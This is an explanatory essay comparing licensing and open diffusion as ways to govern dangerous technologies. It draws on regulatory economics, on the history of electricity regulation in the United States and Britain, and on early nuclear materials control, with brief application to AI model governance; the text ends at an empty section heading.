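# Criteria for deciding whether a technology warrants licensing or open diffusion

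## What licensing and open diffusion mean

Licensing and open diffusion are two ways of governing a technology that can do harm. Under licensing, people need government permission before they make, hold, transfer or use the technology. Under open diffusion, it spreads without prior permission, and society deals with any harm through safety standards, lawsuits and criminal law. Buying plutonium, for instance, requires a license, but anyone may buy a lamp, even though bad wiring can electrocute the owner or burn down the house. Lamp makers need only follow published standards and pay when something goes wrong.

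Governments now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI), and people on each side cite precedents. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) records that Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, while a 2023 statement from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, called for openness and broad access. In practice, either proposal would need several legal instruments, and most existing regimes use more than one.

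### The range of instruments

A good deal lies between a ban and complete freedom.

| Instrument | What the law demands | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody may do it | Selling lead paint for American homes |
| Specific license | A named applicant must pass a review first | Driving a car |
| General license | Anyone who meets published conditions may go ahead, with no individual review | Fitting glowing exit signs in an aircraft |
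| Registration | The maker or user must join an official list | Running a factory that supplies food to the United States |
| Notification | The person must tell an authority beforehand but need not wait for approval | Organizing a protest march in England |
| Standards with inspection | The maker must meet published rules, and inspectors check | Making toys |
| Liability | Nothing beforehand; whoever causes harm pays for it | Selling a ladder that collapses |

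American administrative law defines licensing very broadly. The statutory definition quoted in *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) covers certificates, registrations and even statutory exemptions, as well as ordinary approvals. For comparing technologies, the narrower question of whether an official can refuse permission is more useful. A driving examiner can fail a candidate, whereas a registrar who receives a complete form from a food company ordinarily has nothing to decide.

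The important division among true permissions is between specific and general permits. To issue a specific permit, as Biber and Ruhl describe it, an agency gathers facts about one applicant's plans, deliberates, and writes a permit for that applicant alone. To issue a general permit, the agency considers no particular applicant, but defines a broad category of activity and lets everyone who fits it proceed. According to a review of their work on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, Biber and Ruhl think this division usually matters more than the line between either kind of permit and the non-permit rule closest to it. A license can therefore feel much like freedom if it is general and light, or much like a ban if it is specific and demanding.

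Case-by-case review is expensive, but according to The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, it is worthwhile where the possible harm is large and varies with the circumstances. Where cases are alike, the extra information is of little use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accordingly uses both case-by-case and general licenses. Under the rules in the NRC's *General License Uses of Nuclear Materials*, aircraft may carry luminous exit signs containing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, on a general license, but holders of certain stronger sources must also register.

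The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, also mixes the instruments. It requires companies to register substances that they make or import above one tonne a year, requires special authorization for substances of high concern, and allows EU-wide restrictions on the worst. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, use REACH as a precedent for a national register of advanced AI models. They reject licensing. Developers would report each model before releasing it, and the state would not set mandatory standards. But they would fine developers who fail to register and require other companies to check that any advanced model they use is registered. These rules would make an unregistered model hard to sell, so the scheme would become licensing if the registrar could refuse to register a model.

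A license also has to apply to something specific, which can be a material, a facility such as a reactor, a person such as a pilot, a product such as a new medicine, a use such as a public fireworks display, or an export. The same technology can therefore need a license at one point and none at another. For example, many household smoke detectors contain a tiny amount of radioactive americium. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the company that makes or first distributes such a detector must hold a specific license, while the person who buys, owns and installs it is exempt. An exemption is a rule that frees small quantities, weak versions or certain users from the license. According to the NRC's *License-Exempt Consumer Product Uses of Radioactive Material*, the commission may exempt the public only where it finds no unreasonable risk, and it ensures this by controlling the few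 distributors and by requiring a safe design or a cap on the radioactive content.

Vermeer also notes that the word "technology" usually covers a group of devices, systems and technical knowledge. In his comparison of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, effective regimes relied mainly on controls on physical items, and controls on knowledge were often necessary but seldom enough. Whether "nuclear technology" or "AI" needs a license is therefore too broad a question unless it specifies which part is meant, who would have it, and at what step the license would apply.

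### Rules before the fact and liability after it

Licenses, registration and standards apply before anyone is hurt, while liability applies afterwards. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1984) named four factors that determine which works better.

The choice between regulation and liability depends partly on who knows more about the risk. If the people running an activity understand its dangers better than an official could, liability works better because it lets them choose the precautions and makes them pay for any harm. A farmer, for example, knows which field drains toward the neighbor's well. Sometimes officials know more. A health agency that pools reports from thousands of hospitals can detect a rare side effect that no single doctor would notice.

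The second factor is whether the injurer could pay for the harm. A company with few assets loses no more from a catastrophe than from a smaller accident that bankrupts it, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it no reason to take extra precautions against the catastrophe.

The third is whether the injurer might escape suit. Rose-Ackerman (1994), in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, lists the usual reasons: the harm is spread so thinly that no victim gains much by suing, or it comes from many sources at once, like smoke from an industrial district. Even identifiable injurers often avoid paying. She cites Patricia Danzon's work on California hospitals in 1974, where roughly one patient in 126 was injured by negligent care. At most one in ten of the injured filed a claim, and only 40 percent of claims were paid, so at most about 4 percent of these injuries led to payment.

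Administrative cost, the last of the four considerations, generally favors liability, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while a licensing office must process every applicant. Rose-Ackerman concludes that lawsuits suit events of very low probability. That advice is hard to reconcile with the second consideration, the injurer's ability to pay, when a very rare accident would also be enormous. Leaving such an accident to the courts saves administrative costs, but the injurer could not pay for the harm. The inability to pay seems to matter more, because the savings are small compared with the harm.

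Shavell thought that existing law broadly follows this pattern. The activities that typically lead to lawsuits between neighbors or motorists have the features that favor liability, while activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment have the features that favor direct control.

A companion paper gives the argument a mathematical form. In it Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, lets x stand for what a firm spends on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h for the harm that an accident would do. Society does best if each firm minimizes

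x + p(x)h,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm that faces only liability minimizes something else:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

where q is the probability that victims sue and y is the firm's assets. Take a firm that could do $100 million of damage, owns $20 million and has an even chance of facing suit. It will take the care appropriate to a $10 million accident.

Regulation avoids this dilution because a firm must meet the standard before it may operate. But the regulator in the model knows only how h varies across the industry, not the h of any particular firm, so it must set a single standard. The best single standard is the one that would suit a firm with the average h. If half the firms could do $10 million of damage and half $190 million, all of them must take the care suited to $100 million. The safer firms then spend too much on care and the more dangerous firms too little.

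The better method depends on the size of these two defects. Regulation does better when q or y is low enough, or when firms are much alike; otherwise liability does. Using both is often better than either alone, because liability leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the law requires, so the regulator can lower the legal minimum and burden safer firms less. Adding liability to regulation doesn't help if firms have almost nothing to lose. Regulation is likewise unnecessary alongside liability if firms can always pay damages and victims always sue. In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the hazard that firms do not. Firms that underestimate the danger then take even less care under liability, which strengthens the case for regulation.

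By requiring a specific license, this regulator in effect tries to learn each applicant's h, which it does not otherwise know. This takes staff time and causes delay.

Shavell and Rose-Ackerman disagree about what happens when courts demand more care than the regulator did. Shavell sees the extra care as the benefit of using both regulation and lawsuits. Rose-Ackerman accepts it where a statute sets only a minimum, as federal courts have held that American food and drug law does. Otherwise, she warns, the two systems work against each other, because the agency has already weighed costs against benefits. Their disagreement is about the standard's purpose. Lawsuits improve on a standard meant as a minimum for firms the regulator cannot tell apart, but they undo one meant as a considered judgment about the product at hand.

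The model covers accidents, in which the party who chooses the precautions also does the harm. This limits its use for dangerous technologies, because in deliberate misuse somebody else does the harm, and that person may have no assets and no fear of prison. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) addresses this case. It accepts lawsuits as a reasonable remedy for many harms from AI but considers them weakest at governing how companies develop the most capable systems. Relying on lawsuits there would leave judges and juries to decide how much care a developer owed to strangers whom its customers injured. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues, by contrast, that even sophisticated rules set in advance cannot foresee harms that emerge only once people use a system, and that scholars have neglected what should happen afterwards. Both arguments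 fit Shavell's scheme, since the first questions whether liability will give the right party the right incentive and the second whether the regulator knows enough.

### Two kinds of error

Anyone who decides whether to permit a technology can err by allowing what should have been stopped or by stopping what should have been allowed. Suppose a product would do 1,000 units of harm if it is dangerous and 10 units of good if it is safe. The expected harm exceeds the expected benefit once the probability of danger is above about 1 in 100, so refusal is better past that point. An official who counts only a tenth of the lost benefit will refuse once the probability is above about 1 in 1,000.

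Officials have reason to lean toward refusal or delay. When an agency approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified, their families talk to reporters, and legislators hold hearings. Most people who die because an agency held back a drug never learn that it could have helped them. The applicant knows, but its complaint sounds self-interested. Officials are therefore blamed mainly for wrongful approvals, and requiring more tests is usually safer for their careers.

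This does not prove that licensing is too strict in any given field. Favoring refusal may be correct where the harm would be vast and permanent. Applicants also lobby for approval, and companies that already hold a license may welcome refusals for their rivals. According to the Jotwell review, Biber and Ruhl identify barriers to entry as one of the functions of permits.

Open diffusion errs in the opposite direction from licensing, since anything not forbidden goes ahead and dangerous technologies are discovered when they injure people. Heavy enough liability can still discourage good products. Rose-Ackerman cites research by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, which found that low to moderate expected liability was associated with more spending on research and development, and that only very high liability reduced it.

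### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that regulators who wait for better evidence, hoping to avoid both errors, make control harder. Early in a technology's life, control is possible but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify it. Once the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow," as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

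*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why knowledge of a technology's effects comes late. A young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people build it into products, use it widely and arrange their lives around it. Once they have arranged their lives around it, the technology is also hard to control. A town council could easily have kept cars out of the center in 1905, but it could not have foreseen smog. By the time it could measure the smog, people in the suburbs had no other way to get to work.

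Collingridge thought that societies could still control technology. Genus and Stirling, who complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his arguments, report that he suggested keeping several technical options open, making systems tolerant of mistakes, managing entrenchment as it develops, and being wary of very large units. Many small power stations, for example, leave more room to change course than a few huge ones. These suggestions all favor decisions that people can later reverse.

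On this view, registration and notification are appealing because they give the government information early and commit it to little. McKernon and colleagues support their proposed register partly because it would give officials the information to write better rules later. But a register does not by itself slow entrenchment, and it informs officials only about those who register.

Genus and Stirling note that even when a society lacks working knowledge of a new technology, what it needs to avoid big mistakes may be knowledge about similar decisions. This is the reason to study older technologies, though Vermeer cautions that none of the four he examined is a perfect analogue for AI.

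### Closed, open-weight and frontier models

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model as a service, typically by sending requests over the internet. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. A frontier model is at or near the highest general capability of its time, and it may be closed or open-weight. Since capability is hard to measure in advance, lawmakers have looked for substitute measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds that compare a measurable quantity with a fixed value and subject developers above it to more scrutiny. One such value is 10^26 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of training. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed,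 used a training cost of $100 million. Because the frontier moves, any such threshold needs regular revision to keep identifying the most capable models.

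## Electricity

Electricity spread mostly without permission, but cities and insurers regulated parts of the industry almost from the start. To sell electricity, a company needed a franchise, which was a city's permission to run wires through its streets. Makers of wire and switches, and the electricians who installed them, had to meet safety standards that fire insurers wrote and cities later enacted. Customers needed no permission to turn on a lamp, and a factory owner with a private generator could light the factory without official approval.

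The franchise was a specific license, since a council considered a named company and could reject it. It served mainly to control the use of the streets and the price of current, while standards dealt with most of the danger. The most serious attempt to get American governments to ban a dangerous form of electricity ran from 1888 to 1890 and failed.

### The overhead wires of New York

American cities in the 1880s had two kinds of electric light. Arc lamps, which produced an intense light between carbon rods, lit streets and large halls and ran at thousands of volts. Thomas Edison's incandescent bulbs lit rooms and ran at 110 volts on direct current, which flows one way. From 1886 George Westinghouse sold a rival indoor system that used alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. A transformer can raise alternating current to a high voltage for transmission and lower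 it again near the customer.

Transmitting electricity at high voltage requires less copper. Power is voltage times current, P = VI, and a wire of resistance R loses I²R as heat. Ten times the voltage therefore delivers the same power with a tenth of the current. This cuts the loss to a hundredth in the same wire, or allows a wire with a hundredth of the cross-section for the same loss. Millard explains in *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems* that at Edison's 110 volts, the cost of copper kept a station's customers within about a mile.

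In New York, high-voltage lines shared poles with telegraph, telephone and burglar-alarm wires. An 1884 state law ordered the wires underground, but a local history from CUNY describes a long struggle between the city and the businesses that owned the wires. Insulation rotted in the weather, and bankrupt companies left their wires hanging. In April 1888, a boy died on East Broadway after touching a stray telegraph wire that had picked up current from a lighting circuit.

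On October 11, 1889, John Feeks, a telegraph lineman for Western Union, was working near City Hall on wires that should have carried only low voltage. One of them had touched a high-voltage line several blocks away. The current killed him almost at once, and a lunchtime crowd of thousands watched his body burn in the wires for most of an hour. Three days later, Mayor Hugh Grant ordered the high-voltage arc lights off, and much of Manhattan went dark (Jonnes, 2004, *New York City's First Blackout*). The electric companies won an injunction but lost it in December, and city crews cut down miles of wire. Many streets had no electric light for the rest of the winter.

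The scale of the danger is hard to judge because nearly everyone who counted the deaths had taken a side. Harold P. Brown, an electrical engineer who campaigned against alternating current, gave national totals of 10 deaths from electric lighting in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888 in an October 1889 letter to Thomas Edison. He thought he had found little more than half of the deaths. Spruson, who defended electricity in a letter reposted in 2018 as *Electricity Not as Dangerous as Some Believe*, cited New York's 1,258 accidental deaths of 1888, of which electricity caused 6, illuminating gas 32 and kerosene 17. These figures understate electricity's relative danger, since many more households burned gas or kerosene. Even so, if both counts are roughly right, the older fuels killed more people in New York that year than Brown could attribute to electric lighting in the whole country.

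### The campaign for a voltage limit

Brown had opened his campaign in June 1888 with a letter to the New York Post. Most of his proposed rules were ordinary engineering precautions, such as waterproof insulation, a cap of fifty arc lamps on most circuits and a device to stop the dynamo when a wire touched the ground. The last rule would have banned alternating current above 300 volts. Westinghouse's lines ran at about 1,000 volts. At 300 volts, he would have needed about eleven times as much copper, or (1,000/300)², to carry the same power with the same loss. Edison's system, which never went above 220 volts, would have met the rule without change.

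Edison lent Brown his laboratory and an assistant. Brown killed dogs there and in public demonstrations, and later calves and a horse, to show that alternating current was deadlier than direct current. He also helped New York State obtain Westinghouse generators for its new electric chair, which allowed him to call Westinghouse's product the executioner's current.

The commercial purpose is plain in letters that the New York *Sun* published in August 1889, after someone stole them from Brown's desk. The Edison archive keeps several of them with *Letter from Edison Electric Light Co*, in which the company's treasurer, Frank Hastings, asks Brown to send his pamphlet to officials in Missouri. In March 1889 Brown told Edison that a competitor in Scranton, Pennsylvania, was about to install alternating current, and that he had urged the city to prohibit it above 300 volts. He wanted a testimonial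 to show the mayor, and Edison sent one. Ten days later Brown asked for $5,000 to buy Westinghouse machines for the state's executions and to test their efficiency in public. He wrote that the result would "head off investors, and prick the bubble." *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958) treats the letters as genuine, partly because Brown offered a reward for the thief's conviction.

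After Feeks's death, Edison published *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, in which he proposed a ceiling of 600 or 700 volts for direct current and said he would like to prohibit alternating current entirely. He conceded that high voltage saved copper and land. Forty arc lamps on one circuit need 2,000 volts. Splitting them into four circuits of ten reduces the voltage to 500 per circuit but requires two and a half times as much copper. He thought public safety was worth the expense.

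Edison's model was New York's steam-boiler law, which limited pressure and sent inspectors to check. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a boiler's safe pressure depends on its strength, so a better boiler may run at a higher pressure. Edison wanted a voltage that was safe for the human body however good the wire, because he believed that no insulation could hold high voltage for long. That belief was central to the dispute. It was reasonable in a city full of rotting wires, but engineers were already improving their methods, and in 1888 Sebastian Ferranti designed a station at Deptford, outside London, to transmit at 10,000 volts.

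Edison's company stood to gain from the limit, and it used the panic to advertise. In a notice of October 29, the Edison Electric Illuminating Co. invited the public to visit a station and verify that the voltage never exceeded 230. The company's self-interest does not show that the warnings were false, and later research confirmed that alternating current at the frequencies used for power disturbs the heart more easily than the same amount of direct current. Edison had also feared since 1886 that a badly installed system would kill a customer and set back the industry, and he refused to sell an alternating system whose patents his company had bought.

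Some officials agreed with him. The New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It* reported in October 1889 that the president of the Board of Health favored limiting the current by ordinance and inspection. Brown wrote to Edison the next month that the Health Department had recommended a ceiling of 260 volts. Bills to limit voltage nearly passed in Ohio and Virginia.

Attempts to ban alternating current failed largely because too many towns already depended on it. Hughes notes that when Virginia's legislators considered a bill in February 1890, its opponents pointed out that only two of the state's fourteen cities and towns with electricity used Edison's system. Nationally, Westinghouse already had 68 stations at the end of 1887, against Edison's 121. Cities could also reduce the danger and keep the cheap current by burying or replacing the wires. New York did this, though the city had a dark winter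 as a result.

The campaign then lost its sponsor. Edison had given up control of his company, and in October 1890 it began developing alternating-current equipment. In 1892 it merged with a competitor to form General Electric, which sold both direct-current and alternating-current systems. The Virginia bill had already failed, so the merger cannot explain its defeat, but it helps explain why nobody with money revived the idea.

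### How fire insurers made a safety regime

A fire insurer has to pay for a burned mill no matter who was careless. In 1881, one New England insurer found that 23 of the 65 electrically lit mills it covered had suffered electrical fires within six months. Insurers in Boston, New York and elsewhere began writing wiring rules, but the early rules were crude. Brown complained in his 1888 letter that the wire sold as meeting the underwriters' requirements insulated poorly when dry and hardly at all in the rain, and that electricians called it "undertaker's wire." Insurers could demand approved wire but had no reliable way to tell which wire deserved approval.

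William Merrill trained as an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to UL's *Engineering Progress* (2019). Insurers brought him to Chicago to deal with the electrical hazards of the 1893 world's fair. The next year he opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station, with two employees and $350 of equipment, as UL Research Institutes' *Our History* records. The Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association paid for it. On March 24, 1894, he ran his first test, on an asbestos insulating paper that its maker had described as nonabsorbent and noncombustible, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, in 1901.

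Merrill could test products, but installers also needed to know how to use them, and by 1896 the United States had five competing sets of wiring rules. That year, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, insurers met with Merrill, General Electric, Westinghouse, American Bell Telephone, city officials and engineering societies. They drafted a single set of rules, sent it to about 1,200 people for comment and issued it in 1897 as the National Electrical Code.

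Insurers enforced the rules of the laboratory and the committee, which could not fine or arrest anyone themselves. Around 1900, a manufacturer of wall switches could send a sample to Merrill's laboratory. If it passed, it went on a list of approved fittings that insurers and their inspectors used. The code called for approved fittings, so an electrician who wanted to comply bought from the list. The local insurance board inspected the finished building, and if the wiring fell short, the owner paid a higher premium or could not get a policy at all. Without a policy, it was hard to get a mortgage. The manufacturer's sales therefore came to depend on the laboratory's test, even though no law required it.

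The code gained legal force last. City councils had little expertise in wiring and a finished code was available, so they enacted it by ordinance and appointed inspectors. In many cities an electrician then needed a permit to wire a house, and the power company would not connect the house until an inspector had passed the work. People still needed no license to use electricity, though they often needed one to install it. Meanwhile, UL sent inspectors into factories to check that the switches on sale matched the sample. By 1914 the laboratory had a "new and enlarged plant," as Merrill said in an address that Schulte (2012) reprints in *Fire Protection History-Part 91*.

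Unlike a licensing official, an insurer bears some of the cost of both kinds of error. It pays for the fires if it approves bad wire, and it may lose the customer to a rival if it refuses good wire. It also collects the money for damages in advance, which eases Shavell's problem of the injurer who cannot pay. In practice, local insurers set their rules jointly, so competition did less to discourage them from refusing good wire.

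Private approval can also exclude competitors. A maker of refillable fuses took Underwriters Laboratories to court, and in 1916 the federal Bureau of Standards published a comparison of the maker's fuse with approved ones (listed in The Online Books Page's *More about Underwriters' Laboratories*). In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects wires, recruited 230 people to join the association that then ran the electrical code and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit. They defeated it at the association's annual meeting by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the steel conduit makers could be liable under antitrust law, because the association was a private body whose members had economic reasons to restrain competition, even though many governments routinely adopted its code as law.

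### Franchises, Insull and the state commissions

The supply of current developed differently because suppliers had to use public streets. According to Millard, one of Edison's most valuable early discoveries was that electric lighting would always have to operate under regulation. City councils granted franchises that typically fixed a term of years and set conditions on digging, and sometimes on prices.

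City councils granted many electric franchises. The economist Burton Behling later counted 45 electric companies with a legal right to operate in Chicago in 1907. Some aldermen used franchises for extortion. In 1897 a group of them in Chicago gave a fifty-year franchise to their own company, expecting Samuel Insull, the head of Chicago Edison, to buy it for a high price. Insull had already secured exclusive rights to buy the major manufacturers' equipment there, so the aldermen's company could not build anything, and he bought it cheaply.

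In 1898 Insull, then president of the industry's trade association, proposed that states regulate electric companies. He argued that competition in electricity was wasteful. If the lines along a street of 100 houses cost $5,000 a year, a single company must recover $50 from each house. If two companies each build a line and split the customers evenly, they must recover $100 from each house. One of them eventually fails or buys the other, and customers are left paying a monopoly for two sets of wires. Insull wanted each company to have an exclusive territory, and in return he offered to let a state agency set prices at cost plus a reasonable profit.

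He also favored state regulation because a protected monopoly could borrow more cheaply and because regulation was a defense against the growing movement for cities to own their power companies. Many of his colleagues disliked the idea in 1898 but supported it by 1907, when New York and Wisconsin gave commissions broad power over electric companies. Massachusetts had created a weaker commission in the 1880s. The trade journal Electrical World (1910) ran separate news columns on the commissions of Massachusetts, Maryland and New York, and by 1916 some thirty states had commissions.

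In many states a new supplier now had to show that the public needed it. This was a specific license in the full sense, but a commission could refuse a safe company because the street already had a line. Commissions could also order companies to provide safe service, which did not require keeping anyone out. It is doubtful that customers benefited. The economist Gregg Jarrell found in 1978 that before regulation, the states that adopted it early had lower prices and profits than the other states, and that afterwards both rose relative to those states. This is what one would expect if the companies had wanted protection from competition.

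### Britain's purchase clause

Britain required permission from the beginning, so it offers some evidence on whether permission slows a technology down. Under the Electric Lighting Act of 1882, a company that wanted to lay mains under public streets needed a special act of Parliament or a license or order from the Board of Trade, a government department. Edison admired the section that let the board make safety regulations. Investors were more concerned with the section that let the local authority buy the business after 21 years. The price covered the value of the plant at that date, but not goodwill or future profits.

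Suppose a company spent £100,000 and expected its plant to be worth £40,000 at the end of the 21-year term. Ignoring interest, it had to recover £60,000, or nearly £2,900 a year, before its shareholders earned anything. Parliament extended the term to 42 years in 1888, which lowered the figure to about £1,400 a year, assuming the same final value.

The timing fits the view that the clause had held investors back. The Board of Trade granted dozens of orders in 1883, but hardly any led to a working station, and applications rose sharply after the amendment. Thomas Hughes argued in 1962 that the act was a major cause of Britain's lag behind the United States.

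In 1979, the economic historians Ian Byatt and Leslie Hannah both gave more weight to cheap British gas and immature equipment. Several facts support them. A speculative boom in electrical shares collapsed in the spring of 1882, before the act passed in August. Practical transformers arrived only in the middle of the decade, so the recovery after 1888 had a technical cause as well as a legal one. Local authorities also waited, although the clause did not threaten their own stations, and Bradford opened the first substantial municipal station only in 1889. Their delay is weaker evidence, because many authorities owned gasworks and did not want to compete with themselves. The clause probably discouraged investment that would have been weak anyway.

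The permission rules had two other effects that are easier to see. Because the act applied to digging up streets, the Grosvenor Gallery station in London strung its wires over the rooftops without needing an order. The rule thus encouraged overhead wiring, which was killing people in New York. Local control also kept systems small. Millard describes how the London authorities' independence denied Ferranti's Deptford station the large market it needed. By 1913 London had 65 separate electricity suppliers and ten different frequencies, so a motor bought in one district might not run properly in the next.

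### How fast electricity spread

Electricity took decades to reach most Americans. The 1899 figures come from the economic historian Paul David's 1990 article on the dynamo and the computer, and the later figures for homes and farms come from the Census Bureau's historical statistics.

| Year | Factory machinery driven by electric motors | Homes with electricity | Farms with electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
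| 1899 | Under 5% | 3% | Almost none |
| 1920 | About half | 35% | 2% |
| 1930 | About 80% | 68% | 10% |

Licensing explains little of the delay in factories, since an owner could install a generator without a franchise. David attributes the delay to the old buildings. A steam-powered mill had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, with a belt running down to each machine. Replacing the engine with one electric motor saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because the owner could then spread the work over a single floor and arrange the machines in the order of production. This usually required a new building, and few owners would tear down a mill that still made money.

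Farms got electricity late because a mile of line might serve only two or three customers. Power companies were allowed to build in the countryside but expected to lose money there, so fifty years of open entry had not electrified it. In 1935 the federal government created the Rural Electrification Administration to lend cheaply to farmers' cooperatives, and these loans brought power to more than nine farms in ten by the mid-1950s.

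### Why the harm was tolerable

Electricity kept killing people throughout this expansion, but governments did not require a license to use it. One reason is that each accident was local. A bad connection could burn down a house or even a city block, but the fire did not spread to the next city, and nobody could copy the accident. Accidents were also frequent enough for insurers to learn from. A company that covers thousands of buildings can compare fires in buildings with different kinds of wire and set its premiums accordingly. Its worst possible loss is large but limited to the value of the buildings close enough to burn together.

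The harm was highly visible too. *Fearing electricity* (Sullivan, 1995) describes Americans who both wanted electric light and feared it, and newspapers fed the fear. In an 1888 speech reproduced by Today in Science History, the speaker complained that the deaths attracted notice because they were so rare. The attention was out of proportion to the number of victims, but it brought pressure for repairs within days, and repairs were possible. A fuse, which Edison had put into his first system, cuts off the current when a wire overheats. Crews could take down a dangerous line in an afternoon, and a city could amend mistaken wiring rules the next year.

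Even when the harm was visible, it was not always clear who was at fault. Nobody established which company's current had killed Feeks, so his family would have had difficulty winning a lawsuit. Fire insurance avoided this problem because the insurer paid the owner without first having to determine who was at fault.

But fire insurers paid for damage to buildings, so the deaths of linemen like Feeks cost them nothing. Edison observed that most of those killed worked for the lighting and telegraph companies, but the code of 1897 mainly covered wiring in buildings. Linemen formed a national union in 1891, partly over safety, and states began to make employers pay for injuries at work only around 1911. The Bureau of Standards began work on a separate safety code for power and telephone lines in 1913, 24 years after Feeks died.

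## Nuclear materials

The United States requires a license to hold a kilogram of plutonium but not to study nuclear physics. Governments license fissile material such as plutonium because it is very hard to make and nuclear weapons cannot work without it.

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235 (U-235), whose atoms split easily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spent more than 80 percent of its roughly $2 billion on plants to make these materials. About 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. One of the uranium plants,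 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, filled a building half a mile long.

The line between peaceful and military use of nuclear materials is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero (2024) suggest in *AI and the A-bomb*. They draw it clearly because a country can run power reactors without reprocessing fuel or enriching uranium to bomb grade. But France reprocesses fuel for its civilian reactors, and the machines that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Enriching uranium to 4 percent takes more than half of the work needed to reach bomb grade.

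### The plan of 1946

This overlap was the main difficulty for the five consultants whom the State Department asked in January 1946 how the world might control atomic energy. They included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. Their report is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after David Lilienthal, who chaired the group, and Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee above it. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons would fail if it relied on inspection alone.

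If every country could run reactors as long as it promised not to build bombs, finding plutonium at a reactor would not reveal a violation, since an honest owner would have plutonium too. Inspectors would have to judge what the owner meant to do. The consultants cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant of the Oak Ridge kind would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They doubted that good scientists would take such dreary work. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and might fail to recognize a new type of plant.

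The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed barring every nation from dangerous nuclear activities and assigning them to an international authority, which would own the uranium mines and run the enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. If any country then opened a uranium mine, the mine alone would be a "red light," and other countries could act without waiting for proof of a bomb.

An activity counted as dangerous if it solved, or with small changes could solve, one of the three main problems of making a weapon: obtaining the raw material, producing plutonium or enriched uranium in sufficient quality and quantity, and turning these into a bomb. Safe activities included using radioactive tracers in medicine and operating small research reactors. Nations and companies could carry these out, under license where necessary.

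Power reactors were a marginal case. The consultants would have allowed them outside the authority, under supervision, if they ran on "denatured" fuel, which contained something that made it unsuitable for weapons. They thought a country that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs from it. The public found this more reassuring than the consultants intended. In a follow-up statement reproduced in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, scientists blamed the misunderstanding on secrecy rules that had kept the technical facts out of print.

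The plan depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, the nearest alternative, is useless for this purpose without uranium. If people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, the consultants wrote, protection would be vastly more difficult. They also warned that the boundary between safe and dangerous would move, and it did. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a weapon made with plutonium that it classed as reactor grade, so denaturing offered little protection for plutonium. Denaturing works better for uranium, and American rules still treat uranium enriched to less than 20 percent as much less dangerous.

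The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding a demand that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. Acheson's committee had left open how long America would keep making them, so the Soviets were asked to give up their program while their rival kept its weapons. They abstained when the UN's atomic commission voted in December, and their opposition ended the plan. Nations went on to own their nuclear plants and accept inspection, an arrangement the consultants had thought hopeless.

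### From state ownership to private licenses

Congress meanwhile adopted roughly the same system for the United States that the consultants had proposed for the world. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ownership of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and of nearly all the plants that could make them. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a license to transfer the mined ore unless the quantity was unimportant.

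State ownership left little room for a power industry. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with other countries, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let American companies build and run reactors under license. The government kept title to the fuel and leased it to the companies until 1964, when Congress allowed private ownership. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation.

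Fire insurers had built the safety regime for electricity, but they could not do the same for reactors. In 1957 an AEC study estimated that a severe accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers had no accident record from which to set premiums, and they offered only $60 million of cover per reactor, less than 1 percent of the estimated property damage. Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped the operator's liability at the combined $560 million. This was Shavell's case of an injurer who cannot pay for the harm, in which the threat of lawsuits does not induce enough caution, so the government had to require precautions through specific licenses.

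### How American licenses are graded

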